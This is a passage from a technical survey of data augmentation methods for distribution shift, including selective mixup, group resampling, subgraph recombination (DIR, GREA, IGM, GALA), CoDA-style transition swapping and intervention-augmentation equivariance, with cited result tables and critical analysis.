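They explain the results on MIMIC-Readmission by the share of the more common label, which was 78.2% in the training data and 66.5% in the test data. The best methods drew that label 64.3% of the time, close to its test share. This explanation seems incomplete, because equal-label resampling beat ERM even though it drew the label 50% of the time. That is 16.5 points from the test share, while the original training data was only 11.7 points away.

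Results on the last dataset, CivilComments, were similar to those on Waterbirds. Pairing comments that mention the same identity but have different labels was clearly the best selective-mixup rule, and it worked even better without blending. None of the many combinations of sampling and mixing that Teney and colleagues tried outperformed resampling to equal groups.

### When the shift goes the other way

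Pairing examples with different labels makes the training data more balanced. This helps if the test data are also more balanced than the original training data, a pattern that Teney and colleagues call "regression toward the mean". They found it in all five datasets. In the three from *Wild-Time*, the labels became more evenly distributed over the years. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the pattern comes from the choice of score, because worst-group accuracy counts rare groups as much as common ones.

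If this explanation is right, the same methods should make results worse when the imbalance is greater in use than in training. Teney and colleagues tested this by reversing the Yearbook split, training the model on portraits taken after 1970 and testing it on earlier ones. The methods that had helped on the original split made the results worse on the reversed one.

This is good evidence for the resampling account, which had predicted a failure that no one had reported before. However, reversing the years also changes which hairstyles, clothes and photographs the model learns from. Changing only the share of each label, without reversing the years, would have isolated the cause better.

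The reversed dataset also shows why the pattern is a problem for benchmarks. Teney and colleagues describe much of the improvement as accidental, because it depends on a property that a new dataset may not have. A hospital whose patients become more alike over time could get less accurate predictions by adopting a method that did well on all five datasets.

### Whether the two effects add up

Teney and colleagues ultimately conclude that mixing and resampling have additive and largely independent effects, and that different datasets benefit from one, the other or both. In the 2023 preprint, they credit resampling with "much of" the improvements in earlier work, but in the abstract of the ICML version they credit it with only "some of" them. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) interprets their result as showing that resampling often performs nearly as well as mixup-based methods.

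CivilComments is hard to fit into this reading. The concluding remarks list it among the datasets on which mixing is useful, but in the results, the best pairing rule does better without mixing. Both can be true if mixing helps a model trained on unbalanced data but stops helping once the groups are balanced, so the effects of mixing and balancing would not be additive.

The LISA experiments allow a rough check, because they tested random mixup both with and without extra weight on rare groups. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, from adding random mixup:

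| Dataset | Without extra weight on rare groups | With extra weight on rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +3.1 | +5.8 |
| Waterbirds | −7.5 | −2.4 |
| CelebA | −1.4 | +4.7 |
| CivilComments | +11.2 | −3.1 |

The two columns would be about the same if the effects were additive, but the sign changes on two of the four datasets, and CivilComments shows the pattern just described. The results are averages of only three runs, and the pairs were random rather than chosen. Still, they suggest that additivity is at best an approximation, and that a benefit from mixing on unbalanced data may disappear after balancing.

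### Balancing the groups directly

Resampling would matter less if it were a weak method that selective mixup happened to imitate. But Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that it rivals much more elaborate methods. They balanced groups in two ways. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws those from rare groups more often. They compared both with ERM and GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

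| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 images, so subsampling left 224 images for training, less than 5% of the data. It still had the highest score of the four.

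GroupDRO has the better average because of MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are a spurious clue to contradiction, since 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains one are contradictions. But only 7% of all pairs contain such a word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is not worthwhile here, because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%.

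ERM scored 85.5% on Waterbirds here but 63.7% in the experiments with LISA, although both used the same type of network. The gap of 21.8 points is nearly as large as LISA's gain over its own ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and picked the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out validation examples. Group labels mattered more for this choice than for training. When the team picked by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM, 10.4 for subsampling and 17.2 for reweighting across the four datasets.

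Subsampling and reweighting show the model the same balance of groups but affect training differently. Reweighting repeats the few rare examples many times, and a flexible network can memorise them without learning the stable feature. When Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and allowed only weak weight decay, reweighting lost 12 points on average, while subsampling lost 1.5.

There is also a theoretical argument for discarding data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes. The most extreme examples determine where the boundary between the classes lies, and when extreme values are fairly common, a large group has more of these examples than a small one. In that case, cutting all groups to the same size reduces the worst-group error.

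Blending could plausibly improve on resampling by reducing memorisation. Pairing Waterbirds images by background raises the share of images showing waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 38%, so each of these 56 images appears more than 30 times as often as under ERM. Blending varies the image slightly each time, which should make it harder to memorise. On Waterbirds, however, blending showed no such benefit over the unblended control.

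### Shifts in the source of the data

In a more recent comparison, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026, *DeconDTN-Toolkit*) keep the labels balanced throughout, so balancing them cannot explain any of the gains. They study provenance shift, a change in how the source of the data relates to the label. In one of their examples, a model detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. If one site selected its training notes because they were likely to contain such mentions, the model may learn to associate that site's writing style with substance abuse. Its predictions will then be too high for ordinary notes from that site.

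Tan and colleagues reproduced this problem by subsampling six text datasets. In training, about 80% of the examples from one source and 20% of those from the other are positive, and the test reverses these proportions. In both, the two labels are equally common overall, as are the two sources. A rule that used only the source would therefore be about 80% accurate in training and 20% accurate in the test.

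They fine-tuned the language model BERT with 18 methods, using five random seeds for each. Three of the datasets combine different sources, such as two medical institutions, and in the other three an attribute such as sex, race or genre takes the place of the source. Average worst-group accuracies after the reversal were:

| Method | Three datasets with different sources | Three datasets with different attributes |
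|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Random mixup | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| LISA | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Upsampling | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Random mixup had almost no effect, and LISA improved greatly on ERM only on datasets where balancing did too. Downsampling scored higher than LISA on four of the six datasets, tied on one and was 0.01 lower on MultiNLI. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

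Tan and colleagues did not run a control that trains on LISA's pairs without mixing them, but upsampling is close to one. When labels and sources are balanced, both of LISA's pairing rules draw the four groups equally often, as upsampling does. Compared with upsampling, LISA was 0.02 worse on the first three datasets and 0.04 better on the others. Mixing may therefore give a modest benefit on some datasets, mostly on MultiNLI.

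In their review of earlier work, Tan and colleagues cite the resampling explanation but wrongly attribute the balancing of labels to same-label pairs instead of different-label pairs. The error is understandable, since Teney and colleagues had already complained that the names of LISA's variants differ from paper to paper.

None of these methods solved the problem. On the dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, with route of admission as the source, even downsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of only 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

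### What a study of mixing should compare

A study that credits mixing with an improvement needs to train the same model in at least four ways: with ERM, on the chosen pairs without blending, on the chosen pairs with blending, and with direct resampling to equal groups. Comparing the chosen pairs with and without blending isolates the effect of blending, and comparing the unblended pairs with ERM isolates the effect of resampling. If direct resampling does as well as the blended pairs, there is little practical reason to mix. Adding random mixup, with and without balanced groups, would test whether the two effects are independent.

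To measure the gain from resampling alone, the version without mixing has to use the same selected pairs as the full method. *GradMix* (2025), a selective-mixup method for models that learn new classes in stages, included a variant without mixing, which did worse than the full method. But this variant used the original samples instead of the selected pairs, so the comparison changed both the choice of examples and the mixing.

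Every version also needs the same tuning effort and the same access to group labels in the validation data, because ERM's score on Waterbirds varied so much between studies. Teney and colleagues found large differences between published results for supposedly identical methods, so they reran every baseline in a single code base.

It would also help to report how often each method samples each group alongside that group's share of the test data, as in the Waterbirds table above. If a method does well only when its sampling brings the group shares closer to those in the test data, a second test set that is more imbalanced than the training data will reveal this, as the reversed Yearbook did.

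## Recombining the stable and nuisance parts of different examples

Mixup blends whole examples, so the result contains a diluted version of everything in both. Recombination takes the examples apart first:

1. Split each example into a stable part and a nuisance part.
2. Attach each stable part to the nuisance part of another example.
3. Keep the label of the example that supplied the stable part.

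In the running example, this means repainting each shape in the colour of another training image. If that image is chosen at random, the colour matches the label half the time, so the correlation between colour and label falls from 0.8 to 0, while the correlation between shape and label stays at 0.5. Averaging random pairs, by contrast, left both correlations unchanged. The label also stays at 0 or 1, which avoids the problems of soft labels.

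The choice of the second image must not depend on its label. If it always had the same label as the first, it would usually supply the common colour for that label, and the correlation would stay at 0.8. If it always had the other label, it would usually supply the opposite colour, and the correlation would become −0.8.

In this simple example, random recombination produces the same mix of shapes, colours and labels as resampling to equal groups. The two methods differ more when a group has few examples. On Waterbirds, resampling can only repeat the 56 images of waterbirds on land, but recombination could move any of the 1,057 waterbirds on water to any of the land backgrounds. Resampling needs a group label for every example, while recombination needs a correct split between the stable and nuisance parts.

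### How a network chooses the stable part of a graph

The stable and nuisance parts are hardest to separate by hand in data such as molecules. Datasets represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The label might record whether the molecule inhibits HIV. A few atoms may determine this property, while the rest of the molecule only correlates with it in the training data. Nobody marks the relevant atoms in advance, so the methods below learn the split and the prediction together. They use graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a list of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours.

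Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced a method called DIR, which trains as follows:

1. A GNN gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, based on the similarity of the two nodes it joins. The edges with the highest scores, for example the top 40%, form the stable part, and the others form the nuisance part.
2. A memory bank stores the nuisance parts of all the graphs. DIR pairs each stable part with nuisance parts drawn from the bank.
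3. A second GNN encodes both parts. One classifier makes a prediction from the stable part and another from the nuisance part, and DIR uses the second prediction to scale the first.
4. Training minimises the average loss across the different nuisance parts, plus a penalty on the variance of the loss between them.

The penalty reflects the idea that a model using the stable part should do equally well whichever nuisance part is attached to it. After training, DIR predicts from the stable part alone. Wu and colleagues describe each replacement as an intervention that sets the nuisance part to a particular value, but this is true only if the split between the two parts is correct.

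Their main test, Spurious-Motif, consists of artificial graphs. Each graph joins a motif (a cycle, a "house" or a "crane") to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. In training, each motif has one usual base, which appears with probability *b*. In the test, motifs and bases go together at random, and some bases are larger than in training. Accuracies, in percent, were:

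| Method | Balanced | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 42.3 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.1 |
| DIR without the variance penalty | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Recombination without the penalty accounts for more than half of DIR's gain at every level of bias. All the scores are low, however, given that guessing would be right a third of the time. DIR also separated the motif from the base poorly. Of the five edges it ranked highest, only 26% belonged to the true motif in the balanced data, and only 19% did when *b* was 0.9. The competing methods for selecting subgraphs did even worse, but clean separation can hardly explain DIR's gain.

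The gains were small on two of the three real datasets. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.3% on graphs of sentences labelled by sentiment, where the training and test graphs differed in how densely connected they were. AUROC rose from 76.2% to 77.1% on molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. The gain was larger on handwritten digits converted into graphs, with random noise added to the test graphs. Accuracy there rose from 12.7% to 20.4%, but guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time.

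### Swapping in the space of representations

Joining pieces of two real molecules raises a practical problem, because the result may not be a possible molecule. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, avoid building the combined graph at all. Their method, GREA, gives each node *v* a probability *m*ᵥ of belonging to the stable part, and a second GNN gives the node a representation **h**ᵥ. The two parts of the graph then have the representations

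**h**(stable) = Σ *m*ᵥ**h**ᵥ

**h**(nuisance) = Σ (1 − *m*ᵥ)**h**ᵥ

To recombine graphs *i* and *j*, GREA adds the stable representation of *i* to the nuisance representation of *j* and trains the model to predict the label of *i*. This pairs each stable part in a batch of 100 graphs with the nuisance parts of the other 99, and takes only a few additions. GREA also trains on the stable part alone, and another loss term keeps the stable part close to a chosen size.

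One weakness is that the second GNN processes the whole graph before the split. Each node's representation therefore contains information about its neighbours, so the stable representation can include information from the nuisance part. Liu and colleagues see this context as an advantage. They attribute DIR's poor results on real molecules to its selection of individual edges, which discards the atoms' original surroundings.

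They tested GREA on four datasets of polymers and seven of smaller molecules. The table shows some of the results for one of the two types of GNN they used. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the model explains, and BACE is a set of 1,513 molecules.

| Method | Oxygen permeability (R²) | Melting temperature (R²) | BACE (AUROC) | HIV (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.135 | 0.380 | 0.675 | 0.747 |
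| GREA without swapping | 0.459 | 0.679 | 0.766 | 0.738 |
| GREA | 0.941 | 0.716 | 0.819 | 0.779 |
| Best method that does not recombine | 0.921 | 0.714 | 0.810 | 0.773 |

Swapping clearly helped GREA, most of all on oxygen permeability, which had only 595 polymers. Adding the same form of swapping to DIR raised its R² there from 0.135 to 0.915. But GREA's lead over the best other method was small on all four datasets. The polymer experiments also split training and test data at random, so they measure how well a model learns from few examples, not how well it performs under a distribution shift. The molecule experiments did involve a shift, because their splits separated molecules with different core structures.

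Liu and colleagues also compared the chosen subgraphs of three polymers with what chemists know about them. For one polymer, GREA selected methyl groups and non-aromatic rings, which let more oxygen through. DIR selected double-bonded oxygens, ethers and nitrogen atoms, which earlier experiments had linked to lower permeability, and then overestimated the polymer's permeability. This suggests that GREA found a better split, but three polymers are too few to show how often it does.

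### Combining the swap with mixup

*Graph Invariant Learning with Subgraph Co-mixup for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both recombination and averaging. Its method, IGM, also learns which edges belong to the stable part, but it only caps their share instead of fixing it in advance.

IGM first attaches each stable part to the nuisance part of a graph with a different label, adding random edges between them. With two labels, this reverses the spurious correlation instead of removing it (the −0.8 in the running example). Jia and colleagues therefore treat the original and recombined graphs as separate training environments. They penalise the model if its loss varies between environments or if, as in invariant risk minimisation, the best classifier differs between them. Such penalties work better when the environments differ strongly, and a reversed correlation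 exposes an unreliable feature much more clearly than the small difference between the training sets of Colored MNIST.

The second component is ordinary mixup with random pairs, applied only to the representations of the stable parts. If the split is right, these representations contain no nuisance features for the blended label to be correlated with.

Jia and colleagues tested IGM on their own version of the motif data, with these accuracies in percent:

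| Method | Bias 0.33 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 |
| Mixup of whole-graph representations | 58.3 | 56.6 | 49.8 |
| DIR | 58.7 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| CIGA | 77.3 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| IGM | 82.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 |

CIGA, the strongest competitor, looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label have most in common. Averaging whole graphs made almost no difference, which is consistent with the calculations for random pairs. IGM also scored highest in all eight comparisons on real data, although most of the gains were smaller. Accuracy on Twitter messages rose from 60.8% with ERM to 66.2% with IGM, and AUROC on BACE rose from 77.8% to 82.7%.

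On the three datasets where Jia and colleagues tested the swap and mixup separately, each beat ERM, and removing the swap from IGM lowered performance more than removing mixup did. Replacing IGM's learned split with a frozen one taken from DIR or CIGA lowered performance by 4.6% on average.

DIR did worse than ERM in these experiments when the bias was 0.6 or 0.9, though it beat ERM throughout Wu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different networks and settings, and DIR's scores varied a lot between runs. Still, the reversal shows that swapping subgraphs can fail even on the kind of data designed to demonstrate it.

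### When the network picks the wrong part

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*. In their example, each graph consists of two subgraphs and has a label of +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. The true subgraph disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment. The spurious subgraph disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in another, or 15% in the pooled data.

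Suppose the network mistakes the spurious subgraph for the stable part. Recombination then keeps the spurious subgraph of graph *i*, attaches the true subgraph of a random graph *j*, and gives the result the label of *i*. The spurious subgraph still disagrees with this label 15% of the time, because both come from *i*. The true subgraph comes from *j*, whose label matches that of *i* only half the time. It therefore disagrees with the new label in ½ × 25% + ½ × 75% = 50% of cases, so it no longer carries any information about that label.

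| Training graphs | True subgraph disagrees with label | Spurious subgraph disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 15% |
| Recombined after a correct split | 25% | 50% |
| Recombined after a reversed split | 50% | 15% |

The augmentation has applied the intended operation to the wrong part. Training on the last row encourages a model to use the spurious subgraph even more than training on the original data does. A split that is only partly wrong can also cause this problem. Chen and colleagues note that if the supposed stable part contains pieces of the spurious subgraph, keeping the label is likely to strengthen the link between those pieces and the label.

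Training does not correct the mistake either, because the reversed split has the lower loss. On both original and recombined graphs, the best possible error is 25% with a correct split and 15% with a reversed one. DIR's variance penalty does not help, since the error stays at 15% whichever true subgraph is attached. Training for accuracy after the swap therefore selects whichever subgraph predicts the label better in the training data, which is also what caused the problem under ERM.

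This also explains why Spurious-Motif is a favourable test. Its motif completely determines the label, so a correct split could in principle reach zero error, while predicting from the base gives the wrong label in 10% of cases even at the highest bias. The theory behind DIR makes the same assumption, since its equation for the label contains only the stable part and no noise. In real data, noisy labels or missing measurements can easily make the true subgraph the weaker predictor.

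A molecule may also have more than one relevant part. Aspirin, for example, contains both a carboxylic acid group and an ester group. If a network keeps one of these groups and treats the other as nuisance, recombination replaces the second group but keeps the label, which trains the model to ignore a group that matters.

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find the true subgraph in this family of graphs without further assumptions. They propose two:

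- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious subgraph, there are at least two training environments in which its relation to the label differs, while the relation of the true subgraph stays the same.
- Variation consistency: the same kind of subgraph, true or spurious, is the better predictor of the label in every training environment.

If the first assumption fails, some spurious subgraph behaves exactly like a true one throughout the training data, and even knowing which environment each graph came from would not help tell them apart. For the second, they give an example in which the true subgraph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious one disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both subgraphs disagree 20% of the time, and swapping their names would produce identical data. The formal version of the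 second assumption requires only that the two subgraphs differ in strength within each environment, which they do in this example. The requirement that the same subgraph be stronger in every environment comes from their explanation of the assumption.

### Using a biased model to find the exceptions

Their own method, GALA, looks for training graphs on which the spurious correlation fails. It first trains an assistant model with ERM. If the spurious subgraph predicts the label better than the stable one does, the assistant will rely on it, and the assistant's mistakes will show where the correlation fails.

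GALA then trains the subgraph selector to pick similar subgraphs from graphs with the same label but different assistant predictions, and dissimilar subgraphs from graphs with different labels but the same assistant prediction. These are the same contradicting pairs that SelecMix uses, but GALA compares them instead of blending them.

The counterexample shows why this helps. If the assistant's predictions follow the spurious subgraph exactly, two graphs with the same label but different predictions never have the same version of that subgraph, while two graphs with different labels but the same prediction always do. The true subgraph matches in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the first kind of pair and in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the second. A selector that favours similarity in the first kind and difference in the second will therefore choose the true subgraph, although it is the weaker predictor.

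Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs with three classes, varying how strongly each subgraph was linked to the label. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | True 0.8, spurious 0.6 | True 0.8, spurious 0.7 | True 0.8, spurious 0.9 | True 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM with a subgraph selector | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
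| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

GREA's advantage over plain ERM in the first two columns seems to come from its architecture, because a network that selects a subgraph but never swaps anything did slightly better than GREA in three of the four settings. When the spurious subgraph was the stronger predictor, every method except GALA lost much of its accuracy.

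The results on eight more realistic datasets were less dramatic. GREA did worse than ERM on seven of them. GALA scored highest on all eight, averaging 73.6% against 65.8% for ERM, but most of this difference comes from a graph version of Colored MNIST, where GALA scored 68.9% and ERM scored 21.6%. On the other seven datasets, GALA's average lead was 2.2 points. Six of these seven concern drug-target binding, where the relative strength of the true and spurious subgraphs is unknown.

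GALA also depends on what the assistant learns. By the same calculation, if the assistant followed only the true subgraph, the selector would reject that subgraph. Chen and colleagues argue that ERM learns some of both features when the true one is stronger, and GALA did not lose performance in the first two columns of the table. But like SelecMix, it still relies on an assumption about which features a network will learn.

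Later work still divides each graph into two subgraphs but questions how to find them. *DIVE* (2024) argues that methods that mix subgraphs select the wrong one when networks prefer simple patterns to more complex ones. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) looks for the causal subgraph without invariant risk minimisation, but still assumes that each graph consists of one causal and one spurious part.

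### Independent objects in control data

Data from robots and game-playing agents provide a better basis for the split, because they show what affects what over time. Each data point is a transition, which records the current state, the agent's action and the next state. If two billiard balls are far apart, neither affects where the other will be a moment later. An algorithm can therefore take the first ball's current and next positions from one recording and the second ball's from another, and the combination will still obey the laws of motion. Each object keeps its own next state, which takes the place of the label.

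Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, call this method CoDA. Over a whole game, any ball can hit any other, so a causal graph of the game would connect everything. At most single moments, however, few balls interact, and CoDA relies on this local independence. For each pair of transitions, it proceeds as follows:

1. A mask function determines which parts of the current state and action affect which parts of the next state.
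2. CoDA groups the parts that affect one another and finds a group that is independent of the rest in both transitions.
3. It replaces this group in the first transition with the same group from the second, including its action and next state.
4. It applies the mask function to the new transition and discards the transition if the group is no longer independent.

The last step catches swaps that place one ball in the path of another. Recombining *n* transitions, each with *m* independent groups, gives up to *n*ᵐ combinations, so 1,000 transitions with three groups give up to a billion.

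The swapped parts must be independent within each transition, and they must also follow the same laws of motion in both recordings. In an example from the same paper, a robot moves in two rooms, one with an icy floor. The condition of the floor never changes within either room, so it seems unrelated to the robot's movement. But swapping the floors would create an unrealistic example in which the robot slides on a dry floor as if it were ice.

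Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of the video game Pong with three objects, two paddles and a ball. The agent learned only from recorded transitions, and CoDA learned its mask from the same recordings. The table gives success scores, with a comparison method that generates transitions from a learned model of the game:

| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With model-generated data | With equal amount of CoDA data | With three times as much CoDA data |
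|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the recorded data. The agent played the same game in training and testing, so this is mainly evidence of faster learning, not of robustness to distribution shift.

In a second experiment, errors in judging which objects were independent made CoDA less effective. In a simulation with moving and colliding objects, CoDA always did best with the true mask, taken from the simulator. A learned mask also beat ordinary training, but by much less. When Pitis and colleagues used the same network to predict future states instead, the agent did poorly, so judging whether two objects interact seems to need a less accurate model than predicting what they will do. They warn that a badly fitted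 mask can create physically impossible data and harm the agent. For two robot tasks, they avoided learning a mask by treating objects more than 10 cm apart as independent, which roughly doubled the speed of learning.

CoDA can't recombine objects that share an influence, such as two objects that respond to the same action. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by learning a separate model of how each part of the state changes, given only the parts that affect it. It generates new combinations of states and actions, uses these models to predict what happens next, and trains the agent on the results. In the paper's example, an American driver in Britain combines long experience of driving on the right with a little experience on the left to imagine city manoeuvres in the left lane.

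They also prove that such a model needs far fewer examples, if the structure is known and the numbers of states and actions are finite. For |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, the standard bound on the number of examples grows with |*S*|²|*A*|. If the dynamics divide into *k* mechanisms of equal size, and there are *m* different patterns of interaction, this becomes

*m* *k*² (|*S*|²|*A*| / *m*²)^(1/*k*)

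leaving aside constants and a factor that both bounds share. Three objects with 100 possible positions each have a million joint states. With ten actions and a single pattern of interaction, the first expression is 10 trillion and the second about 190,000. The model must then be accurate for many combinations that never occurred in training.

The agent's decisions do not benefit automatically, because two pool balls that are independent now may collide three shots later, and a good plan depends on both. MoCoDA therefore trains the agent on the generated transitions instead of relying on it to generalise from the recordings. Pitis and colleagues report that an agent trained this way solved a robot manipulation task that was outside the original data and that standard methods failed to solve.

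*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) addresses a spurious correlation in robot demonstrations. In its example, every demonstration shows a robot opening a microwave before sliding open a cabinet. The robot may learn to slide the cabinet only when the microwave is open, and then fail when the microwave is closed. The paper's method, CAIAC, breaks this correlation by inserting a closed microwave from an earlier moment into the recording of the sliding motion.

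To decide which objects it can replace, CAIAC estimates the influence of the robot's action *A* on the next state *S*′ⱼ of each object *j*:

*C*ʲ(*s*) = I(*S*′ⱼ ; *A* | *S* = *s*)

CAIAC uses the mutual information between the action and an object's next state, given the current state *s*. This measures how much knowing the action helps to predict what the object will do. A neural network predicts the object's next state for many sampled actions, and the measure is zero if the predictions are all the same. If the measure is below a fixed threshold, CAIAC treats the object as unaffected and replaces its current and next states with those from another recording in which the same object was also unaffected.

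If the threshold is too high, CAIAC replaces objects that the robot is moving, and the robot learns from the new data that its actions have no effect on them. If it is too low, CAIAC replaces very little and the spurious correlation remains. The method also assumes that objects rarely affect one another, which is reasonable for a microwave and a cabinet but not for a stack of plates.

Unlike CoDA, CAIAC does not check the new transition. A swap could therefore put a kettle in the path of the robot's arm even though the recorded next state shows that the kettle has not moved. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept a small share of such impossible transitions because a check would rely on the influence model in unfamiliar states, where it is unreliable. In simulated kitchen and object-moving tasks, they report substantially better robustness to distribution shifts.

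These methods have an advantage over those for graphs because they test independence by what affects an object's motion rather than by which part best predicts a label. A strong spurious correlation with success is therefore not enough to make an object look stable. However, these methods need a state that is already divided into objects, which a camera image does not provide.

### Swapping patches and internal activations

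PatchMix applies recombination to few-shot image classification, where a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. It replaces some patches of an image with patches from an image of another class. Each patch keeps the label of its source image, whereas mixup would give the combined image a single blended label. Because neighbouring patches can have different labels, the model can't classify a patch of a dog by the lawn around it.

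PatchMix does not need to know which patches show the object, but this limits what it can correct. It removes only the influence of one patch on the classification of another. A patch of lawn from a photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog", so the link between the lawn and the label remains.

Interchange intervention training moves the swap inside the network. Researchers first specify a causal model of the task and choose which of the network's internal activations should represent each of its variables. Suppose that the task is to add three numbers, and that the causal model first computes the sum of the first two and then adds the third. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), training proceeds as follows:

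1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations assigned to the intermediate sum, which should represent 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same replacement in the causal model, which gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves towards 12.

The target differs from 6 and 15, the correct answers for the two original inputs. This method calculates a new label from the causal model, so it can swap stable parts as well as nuisance parts. The other methods in this section keep an existing label. In the running example, replacing the activations for colour should leave the predicted label unchanged, and replacing those for shape should change it whenever the two shapes differ.

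In interchange intervention training, researchers choose the variables in advance, so the network cannot swap the roles of shape and colour as it can when it learns its own split. But the training cannot correct a mistaken causal model. If researchers wrongly specified that the label depends on colour, the training would teach the network to rely on colour.

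## When an augmentation counts as a simulated intervention

Recolouring a photograph on a computer can replace a trip to another landscape only if both would give the same picture. Ilse and colleagues write this requirement as an equation, which they call intervention-augmentation equivariance:

aug(*f*(*h_d*, *h_y*)) = *f*(do(*h_d*), *h_y*)

As before, *h_d* stands for effects of the domain, such as background colours, and *h_y* for effects of the label, such as body shape. The function *f* generates an image *x* from both. On the left, a random edit, aug(·), changes the image after *f* generates it. On the right, an intervention sets *h_d* to a random value before *f* generates the image and leaves *h_y* unchanged. The condition holds if, for every edit, there is an intervention that gives the same image. The edited images, with their original labels, then have the same distribution as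 data from a real intervention.

A two-pixel image, simplified from a linear example in the same paper, shows when swapping pixels simulates an intervention on the domain. Suppose the domain adds *a* to the left pixel and *b* to the right one, while the label adds *s* to both. The image is (*a* + *s*, *b* + *s*). Swapping the pixels gives (*b* + *s*, *a* + *s*), the same image that would have resulted from exchanging *a* and *b* beforehand. But if the label adds *s* only to the left pixel, the swap also moves *s* to the right pixel, which no intervention on the domain alone could do.

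Many common edits form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Hue, for instance, is an angle on the colour wheel, so changing it amounts to a rotation. Write *g* · *x* for the image *x* with every hue turned by the angle *g*. If turning the hues in the scene has the same effect as turning them in the finished image, and if the features *h_y* do not involve hue, then

*g* · *f*(*h_d*, *h_y*) = *f*(*g* · *h_d*, *g* · *h_y*) = *f*(*g* · *h_d*, *h_y*)

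The last expression is an intervention on *h_d*, so the condition holds. When the angle is drawn uniformly from the full circle, every final hue is equally likely whatever the original was, so hue is no longer related to the label. A narrow range of angles would not remove this relation. Red and green are 120° apart, for example, so rotating each by at most 30° leaves them easy to distinguish.

The running example has two colours, so its group has two elements, keeping the colour and swapping it. Choosing between them by coin toss is the random repainting described earlier, which raised accuracy in use from 10% to 75%.

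Real photographs seldom meet the condition exactly. Shifting the hues in a picture of a cow changes the colour of both the grass and the cow's coat. The coat's colour depends on the animal, so a new landscape would not have changed it. The edit may still help if body shape is enough to recognise a cow, but it only approximates the intervention.

### Choosing edits with a domain classifier

Ilse and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses which edits to use from a list of ten: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scale, shear, and vertical and horizontal flips.

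1. Split the images from the training domains into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each edit, train a classifier to recognise the domain from edited training images, and record its accuracy on the validation images.
3. Keep the edit with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, and any others within its standard error.

The label classifier is then trained by ERM on images with the chosen edits. The idea is that an edit that randomises *h_d* should make the domain harder to recognise.

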